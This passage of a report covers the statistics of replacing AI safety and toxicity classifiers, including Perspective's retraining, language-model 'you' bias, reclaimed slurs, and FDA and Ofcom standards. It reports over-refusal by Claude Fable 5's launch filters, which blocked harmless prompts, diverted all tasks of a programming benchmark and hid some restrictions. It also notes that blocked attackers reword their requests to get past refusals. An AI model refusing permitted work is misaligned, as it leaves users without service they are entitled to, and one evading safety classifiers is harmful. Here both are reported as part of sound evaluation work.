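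Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live block, where it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Blocked attackers learn which wording triggered the refusal and can try another, while silent flagging gives them no such feedback. But with flagging, the harmful answer has already reached the user. That is reasonable for a scam run from one account over several weeks, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon after a single answer.

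## Cases where replacing the classifier changed the conclusion

Results can change after a replacement because the new classifier is better or worse, but also because of sampling error, different traffic, a different definition of harm or a different threshold. A larger sample reduces only sampling error. Running both classifiers on the same content rules out different traffic, and setting both to flag the same share of that content removes most of the threshold's effect. The operator then needs human labels, made under a written policy, to tell whether the remaining disagreements come from mistakes or from different definitions of harm.

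### Perspective's unannounced retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an older version. It announced updates in an online group but said that it couldn't announce them all. Many researchers nevertheless treated Perspective as a fixed instrument. Hartmann and colleagues found 50 studies of online discussion and 61 evaluations of language models that used its scores as measurements.

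In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to the classifier affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

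In the published scores, 22.0% of the prompts were toxic, with a 95% interval of about ±0.3 points. After rescoring in 2023, the share was 11.8%. The interval allows for a different sample of prompts but not for a different classifier, so using a million prompts would have narrowed it without bringing it any closer to the 2023 result.

Scoring the same 100 randomly chosen prompts with both versions would have revealed the retraining. About ten prompts would have changed from toxic to non-toxic and probably none the other way, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002 for a ten-to-zero split. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of this kind, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

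A change in traffic can't explain the fall, because both versions scored the same text. The threshold also stayed at 0.5, although lower scores from the new version would have had the same effect as raising it. A change of scale alone would have moved every affected prompt in the same direction, but 232 prompts were newly classified as toxic, so the model also ranked some text differently. Some changes were clearly corrections, such as a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Nobody has labeled the 10,000 prompts to count the other corrections, but labeling a random 200 would give the share to within about 7 percentage points.

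The fall in toxic labels on this prompt set is probably larger than a website would have seen. The set includes 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the old Perspective score range, so it contains an unusual amount of text that the old version overrated. About 46% of the toxic prompts changed label, compared with 0.3% of the non-toxic ones. At the same rates, a site where the old version flagged 1% of comments would have had about a sixth fewer flags, rather than half as many.

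Retraining Perspective also changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that scores each model's text when it adds the model. HELM's table therefore mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring the stored text changed the results of 13 models and caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as the share of its text scored as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

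Sampling error matters more for this ranking than for the prompt set. After rescoring, the models ranked 17th to 34th were within two percentage points of one another. With 1,000 prompts and five continuations of each, the interval for a model at 9% is at best ±0.8 points. More prompts would have helped show which of these models really differed, but would not have revealed that some scores came from an older classifier.

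After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to evaluate successors against it. A website's own comments may look quite different from those texts, so a site that still has access should score a sample of them before the closure and keep both the text and the scores.

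### Language models in place of Perspective

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) tested what happens when language models replace Perspective in research on online conversations. It used 1.25 million comments from news sites, most of them rated by four crowd workers. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, which was true of 7.6% of comments. Yue and Vance compared these labels with those from seven language models and seven conventional classifiers, running each classifier at two thresholds. Perspective no longer accepted new users, so Yue and Vance used Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data, in its place.

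The language models tended to mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

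This bias changes conclusions about conversations because people say "you" more often when they reply. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore makes more false alarms deeper in a thread, and conversations seem to become more toxic as they continue. The table shows four patterns researchers have looked for in such data. The first three rows give changes in the toxic share in percentage points. The last row gives the risk that a reply to a toxic comment is toxic, divided by the same risk for a reply to a non-toxic comment.

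| Regularity | Crowd majority | Crowd votes at Haiku's flag rate | Detoxify at the crowd's flag rate | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each further level of reply | −0.12 | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.93 |
| Each doubling of a thread's length | +0.15 | +0.71 | +0.22 | +1.93 |
| Each doubling of an article's comment section | +0.32 | +0.93 | +0.32 | +1.43 |
| Risk ratio for replies to toxic comments | 2.39 | 1.60 | 2.70 | 1.80 |

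Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, almost three times as many as the crowd, so a lower threshold could explain part of the difference between their results. To test this, Yue and Vance kept the human judgments but changed the threshold, ranking comments by their share of toxic votes and flagging as many as Haiku had. Toxicity still fell slightly with each level of reply, so a lower threshold doesn't explain why it rose under Haiku's labels. The threshold does explain about a third of the gap between Haiku's and the crowd's results for thread length, and all of the difference in risk ratio, which was lower for Haiku.

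They also matched the flag rates in the other direction. On a sample of about 61,000 comments, they asked Haiku to rate toxicity from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated comments, about as many as the crowd had. The gap between Haiku's result and the crowd's for each level of reply shrank from 1.19 to 0.39 points. The gap was only 0.51 points even when Haiku's ratings flagged 20% of comments, so most of the reduction came from the new question, which used Perspective's definition of toxicity and a finer scale. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, most of the reduction came from the lower flag rate. At matched rates, all seven language models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

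Different thresholds explained almost all of the disagreement between two conventional classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP. At their usual settings, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments and IMSYPP flagged 37.3%. The estimated rise in toxicity with each doubling of an article's comment section was 0.15 points with Detoxify and 1.58 points with IMSYPP. When the thresholds were set so that both flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the estimates were 0.32 and 0.34, close to the crowd's 0.32.

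Haiku's errors changed the conclusion more often in larger samples. In 70% of samples of 10,000 comments, Haiku's labels and the crowd's led to different conclusions about whether toxicity rises, falls or does neither with depth. In samples of 100,000, the conclusions differed every time. In 48% of these larger samples, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the crowd's showed a significant fall. In most of the others, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the crowd's showed no significant change.

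A classifier can have high overall agreement with human labels and still reverse a trend, because overall agreement doesn't show where in a conversation the errors occur. At matched flag rates, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than those of Google's Gemma 3 did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but toxicity rose with conversation depth according to Haiku and fell according to both Gemma and the crowd. Correcting for Haiku's average error rates, as in the Rogan-Gladen method, makes the problem worse by increasing the rise from 0.93 points to 2.02, because Haiku's error rates vary with depth.

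The crowd might have overlooked hostility that the language models noticed, especially since the raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Two checks make this unlikely to be the main explanation:

- Yue and Vance looked only at comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive. Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8% with no second-person words to 43% with four or more.
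- Other raters had judged about 9,900 of the replies with the preceding comment in view, and their labels also showed no rise with depth.

An experiment suggests that the word "you" itself contributes to the gap between Haiku's result and the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person in 24,116 comments removed 67% of the gap, though human raters did not judge the rewritten comments. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself widened the gap by 0.26 points, and showing it the preceding comment widened the gap among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points.

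If a news site switched to Haiku, the bias would cause more false alarms for people who reply to one another. It could also affect comparisons between sites. The crowd's labels clearly separated 74 pairs of news sites by their share of toxic comments, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

The effect may be smaller on other services. Yue and Vance tested five more collections: two from Reddit, one from the social network Gab, one from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one of chatbot conversations. On the four forum collections, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 3 to 8 points more often than other harmless comments, even when the question matched what the human raters had looked for. In the chatbot conversations, a second-person word made no overall difference, so applying the news-comment result to a chatbot's safety classifier would require a separate test.

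A modest number of human labels can expose the bias if the comments to label are chosen well. Yue and Vance propose labeling more of the comments that most affect the result and whose labels are hardest to predict, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In simulations with 1,000 labels, the typical interval for the change per reply level was ±0.54 points, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's 0.93. Even with 8,000 labels, the interval was ±0.16, too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

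### Reclaimed slurs

A small targeted test can reveal a failure that a large general one would hide. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested how Perspective and eight possible successors treat reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The test used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

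WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. With about 177 such posts, the lower end of the 95% interval for its flag rate is 98%, so the sample is more than large enough to show that WildGuard is unsuitable for this kind of speech. The systems generally agreed little with the annotators, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30, and agreed least for the slur against Black people. Perspective was also among the weaker systems, so replacing it doesn't necessarily make matters worse.

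The sample is too small for finer comparisons. Llama Guard 3's F1 was only 0.01 higher than the general-purpose Llama 3's, which is almost no evidence that it is the better model. For a single slur, the interval for a kappa near zero is roughly ±0.2. More posts would settle such comparisons but wouldn't show how often reclaimed slurs occur on a particular platform.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the targeted group, which Perspective, WildGuard and Llama Guard couldn't detect from the text. WildGuard is meant to classify requests to a chatbot, but Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" label as a prediction that the slur was derogatory. Its failures on these posts would matter to a social network that adopted it, but they don't show how well it classifies chatbot requests.

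Chance and Chang also used different thresholds, 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score and 0.5 for ShieldGemma, and didn't match the systems' flag rates. They then added an instruction to ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate its policy, which raised its F1 for recognizing reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction therefore acted partly like a higher threshold and could let more abuse through. An operator can check this by raising the original version's threshold until the two versions' flag rates match, then comparing their results on the same posts.

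### Claude Fable 5's launch filters

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If one of its classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes correct flags as well as false alarms.

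*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes early complaints from users, including bug reports about harmless messages and an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. These complaints show that false alarms happened but not how often, because nobody knows how many harmless requests went through without a complaint. Users also can't report restrictions they can't see, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially hid its restrictions on work to develop rival AI models, then apologized and made them visible.

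The effect of the same filters depended heavily on the traffic. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that they diverted 100% of the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, to the weaker model. This is consistent with the average of less than 5%, since most sessions look nothing like that benchmark. A larger sample of ordinary sessions would have made the average more precise, but a programming company would still have had to run its own requests through the filters to learn how many would be diverted.

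The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced on 30 June flagged harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic gave no count. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology classifier that reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

Most of that reduction probably came from a change in which requests the classifier was meant to block. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It rewrote the rules for the new classifier to allow ordinary health and education questions, such as help with lab results, but still block virology, toxicology and molecular design. Diverting a question about a blood test therefore followed the launch policy but would be a false alarm under the August rules. Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, the range of probably harmless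 requests that it blocks as a precaution, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

The 85% reduction in diverted requests doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful ones. Suppose the old filter diverted 200,000 biology requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 30,000. The reduction is 85% whether those 30,000 include all 1,000 harmful requests or only 900. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no miss rate. Counting diversions over a longer period wouldn't reveal the miss rate. Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same set of requests judged harmful under the August rules.

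## What published evaluations and official standards require

Developers often publish a safety result without the counts a reader needs to judge it, as Anthropic did with its retrained biology classifier. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine reported the correlation between related outcomes. These disclosures concern chat models, but the same omissions make a safety classifier's results just as hard to interpret.

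### Four prompts out of 328

The only complete result appears to come from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a chat model from 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and four drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive responses rather than prompts. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the five responses to it. If each of the other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total was between about 5 and 18, a rate of 0.3% to 1.1%.

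An operator testing a safety classifier must also state what it counts as one trial. Many classifiers always give the same input the same score, so running them five times on the same prompts adds no information. A classifier that writes out its reasoning may change its verdict between runs, but five runs on each of 328 prompts still form only 328 clusters.

### What eight test suites could detect

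None of the eight test suites in Kaur's power calculation could reliably detect a fall in a chat model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the figures for four of them.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting the halving |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts only | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power takes roughly 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test with a 5% error rate, and 4,670 in a two-sided test. If the worse model failed on 8% of prompts instead, half of the suites would have enough power. The suites are more useful for setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate than for comparing two models. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate when no prompt produces harm.

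These percentages depend on the assumed failure rates and the number of prompts, not on the quality of each suite. XSTest's harmless prompts measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes both because developers cite them to support the same claims about safety. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples. If both models answered the same prompts, and the better one failed only where the worse one did, about 1,300 prompts would be enough, which is still more than AdvBench or HarmBench contains.

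The same calculation applies to classifiers, but their error rates are usually higher. Detecting a drop in miss rate from 10% to 5% takes about 340 harmful examples per classifier, so a suite that is too small to compare chat models may be large enough to compare classifiers. An operator who needs to show only non-inferiority would use the non-inferiority margin instead of the 5-point drop. The operator would also need a separate set of harmless examples to measure false alarms, which have no equivalent in a chat model's harm rate.

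### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a template that developers would fill in for each category of harm before relying on a clean red-team result. The table lists the template's main fields. The right-hand column, which isn't part of the template, adapts them to a classifier replacement.

| Field for a chat model | Equivalent for a replacement classifier |
|---|---|
| Harm category and the threat it represents | Harm category and the policy that defines it |
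| Fixed prompts or an adaptive campaign | Benchmark, red-team trial or sample of live traffic |
| Trial unit | Request, exchange, conversation or campaign |
| Exact numbers of trials and harmful outcomes | Harmful examples and misses, harmless examples and false alarms |
| Responses per prompt, their correlation and the effective sample size | Variants per template or messages per user, with the same two figures |
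| Upper confidence limit, with and without an adjustment for clustering | Intervals for the loss of recall and the rise in false positives |
| Smallest detectable effect, fixed in advance, and power | Non-inferiority margins and power |
| Evidence threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Relative cost of a missed harm and a false alarm |
| Method's success rate against unsafe and acceptable models | Method's success rate against weak and strong classifiers |
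| Gap between known and unfamiliar attacks | Recall on public and newly written prompts |

Most of this takes little extra work because the developer already has the counts. The success rates are harder to obtain because the developer has to try the same attack method on reference models. The template has no field for a comparison with an earlier model, so an operator replacing a classifier would have to add the number of discordant pairs in each direction.

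For clustered results, Kaur rejects the shortcut of putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The template instead calls for a method that models the clustering, such as a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families of prompts. This rule may be stricter than necessary for ordinary error rates. In Anglin's simulations, a similar shortcut with the Agresti-Coull interval had close to 95% coverage with 20 people. Its reliability is less certain when a test has few or no failures.

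Some published evaluations already follow part of this advice. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six AI models that refuse a harmful request in text still carry it out through software tools. They give exact 95% intervals, following the protocol of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark, and correct 18 planned comparisons for multiple testing. However, exact intervals assume independent trials, and they ran each of 42 attack scenarios 54 times per model, under different instructions and settings. If results from the same scenario had an intra-class correlation of 0.1, each model's 2,268 trials would have an effective sample size of about 360.

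Kaur also wants developers to publish their harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy a model. Official standards call for some of this, but mostly for products other than chatbot classifiers.

### What official standards set

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests, which raise many of the same statistical problems as safety classifiers. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers the evidence for a new test, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to devices that use AI. An international forum of device regulators describes the same kind of plan (IMDRF, 2026). *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), from the UK communications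 regulator Ofcom, contains draft standards for tools that detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA).

None of these documents sets a sample size for replacing a harm detector.

| | Sample size | Interval | Comparison with the existing tool | Margin fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, diagnostic tests | None | Two-sided 95% | With the best available method or, failing that, another test | None |
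| FDA and IMDRF, planned changes | Left to the plan | Left to the plan | Left to the plan | Acceptance criteria, proposed by the manufacturer |
| Ofcom, harm detection | None | None | With other models, not necessarily the one in use | None |

### Medical tests

FDA recommends reporting results as fractions, such as 490/500, as well as percentages. In its worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 patients with a condition, a recall of 86.3% with a Wilson interval of 74.3% to 93.2%. The test correctly clears 168 of 169 patients without the condition. The recall interval is 19 percentage points wide, but the example only illustrates reporting and doesn't show that 51 patients are enough. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, advises on choosing the reference standard and the patients but doesn't address the basic statistical questions of study design.

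Some of FDA's advice applies directly to safety classifiers. If a test can return an unclear result, FDA warns against discarding those cases and suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Harsh and colleagues did this with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts. When developers compare a new test with an imperfect one, FDA wants them to report "positive percent agreement" rather than recall. The 78% that Anthropic found when it compared Claude's self-assessment with a stronger classifier is a positive percent agreement.

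FDA also warns against estimating recall by rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree. A valid estimate needs a reference standard and at least a sample of the cases on which they agree. FDA adds that rechecking disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. This limit applies to recall and the false-positive rate, but not to counts, which could be compared from the disagreements alone in the earlier shadow deployment.

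### Planned changes to AI devices

The change plan comes closest to a rule for replacing a classifier. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time.

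According to IMDRF, the device must keep its original purpose, and the plan must include acceptance or performance criteria defined in advance. Setting the criteria in advance prevents a manufacturer from choosing them after seeing the results. FDA slides on change plans for medical devices in general also list acceptance criteria among the proposed contents.

An acceptance criterion isn't necessarily a non-inferiority margin. If a plan required a recall of at least 85% and the existing version had 92%, the new version could lose seven points and still pass. A similar plan for safety classifiers would also suit a routine update better than a switch to a supplier that defines harm differently, because the switch might change the tool's purpose.

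### Ofcom's minimum standards

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The UK government published the final accreditation standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. In Ofcom's May draft, a product must score at least 80 out of 100 for its performance metrics and at least 40 for each of the other objectives, such as the quality of its test data.

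The 80 points are a grade for evidence, not a recall of 80%. For each question, assessors give five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and otherwise none. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives five sample questions about performance metrics. With those five, a developer would need 20 of 25 points, so it could pass with full marks on four and none on the fifth.

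Ofcom lists only the false-positive rate as mandatory, and includes recall and the miss rate among its examples of other relevant metrics. The emphasis on false positives protects users from wrongful suspicion, a risk that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised in its response to Ofcom. But an operator replacing a classifier would learn little from the false-positive rate without also knowing how much harm the new classifier missed.

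For full marks on overall performance, a developer needs independently verified and "statistically robust" results from large, varied tests, including the mean and variance of each metric. Ofcom doesn't define how large the tests or how robust the results must be. Readers would also need the number of examples or test runs to calculate a confidence interval from the mean and variance. Another sample question asks for comparisons with other methods on real data, and full marks require "comparable (or superior)" performance in key areas. Ofcom gives no margin for "comparable", so it could allow a loss of one point or ten.

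Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) explains why the draft doesn't specify the test data. The National Crime Agency, a UK police body, asked for explicit ratios of illegal to harmless content. Ofcom replied that even if it required a dataset or ratio, it would have no easy way to check that developers had run their tests honestly. Cyacomb, a supplier of detection software, asked which changes would take a product outside its accreditation. Ofcom said it would consider the effect of software updates when it implements the scheme, so the May documents don't specify when a new version of a classifier needs new evidence.

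In December 2024 Ofcom considered testing products itself or through a third party, which would have made them easier to compare. The tests would have set thresholds for ten metrics, including the miss rate and the false-positive rate. The test data might have been mostly harmless, with extra examples that resemble illegal content, such as legal pornography. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent tests in favor of the audit.

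The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, but it similarly leaves open how to measure it. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) identified several ways to report recall under the Act's wording and asked for legal clarification.

### A fixed minimum or a stated margin

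A regulator could require a fixed minimum, such as 1,000 harmful examples. This would be easy to check and stop suppliers from basing a claim on 50 examples. Voluntary reporting has a poor record, judging by Kaur's nine disclosures and Singh's audit, in which none of 16 claims about compressed models included a margin. A number is also less open to interpretation than a general principle. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on a separate set of Ofcom proposals, asks whether those proposals are principles-based or merely vague.

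However, no single sample size suits every replacement. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of harmful examples, 1,000 examples are enough for a margin of two points but far too few for a margin of one. A supplier could also reach 1,000 by writing 25 variants of each of 40 templates. For rare harms, or images that are illegal to possess, an operator might never find enough examples and would have to keep a worse classifier.

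When a rule requires a margin and a confidence interval, the sample size needed depends on the case, because a sample that is too small gives a wide interval and fails. DxGoals, software from FDA (2025), works similarly. The user states the prevalence of a condition and the risk that a positive or negative result should imply, and the software checks whether the test's confidence limits meet those goals. In one example, 0.5% of patients have the condition, a positive result must mean a risk of at least 1%, and a negative result must mean a risk of at most 0.25%. The test passes with only 35 affected patients, 32 of whom it detected, because a positive result only has to double the odds of having the condition.

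An operator could set a similar goal for precision, such as requiring at least 10% of flags to be correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, recall must then be at least 111 times the false-positive rate. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 harmful examples and flags 5 of 1,000 harmless ones has a ratio of 180, but the lower 95% confidence limit is about 75, so it fails. If it instead flags 50 of 10,000 harmless examples, the ratio is the same but the lower limit rises to about 135, so it passes.

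The main objection to this approach is that a supplier or operator can choose a lenient margin. With a margin of ten points and the same 6% disagreement, the formula gives a sample size of only about 40 harmful examples, and the example service could miss up to 100 more harmful exchanges a day. Outside review of the margin, as in the FDA's change plans, addresses lenient margins more directly than a minimum count does. A low minimum would still guard against tests with only two or three discordant pairs, provided it counted independent examples.

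Neither rule ensures that the examples resemble real traffic. The FDA notes that adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias, so a regulator would have to assess the source of the examples separately.
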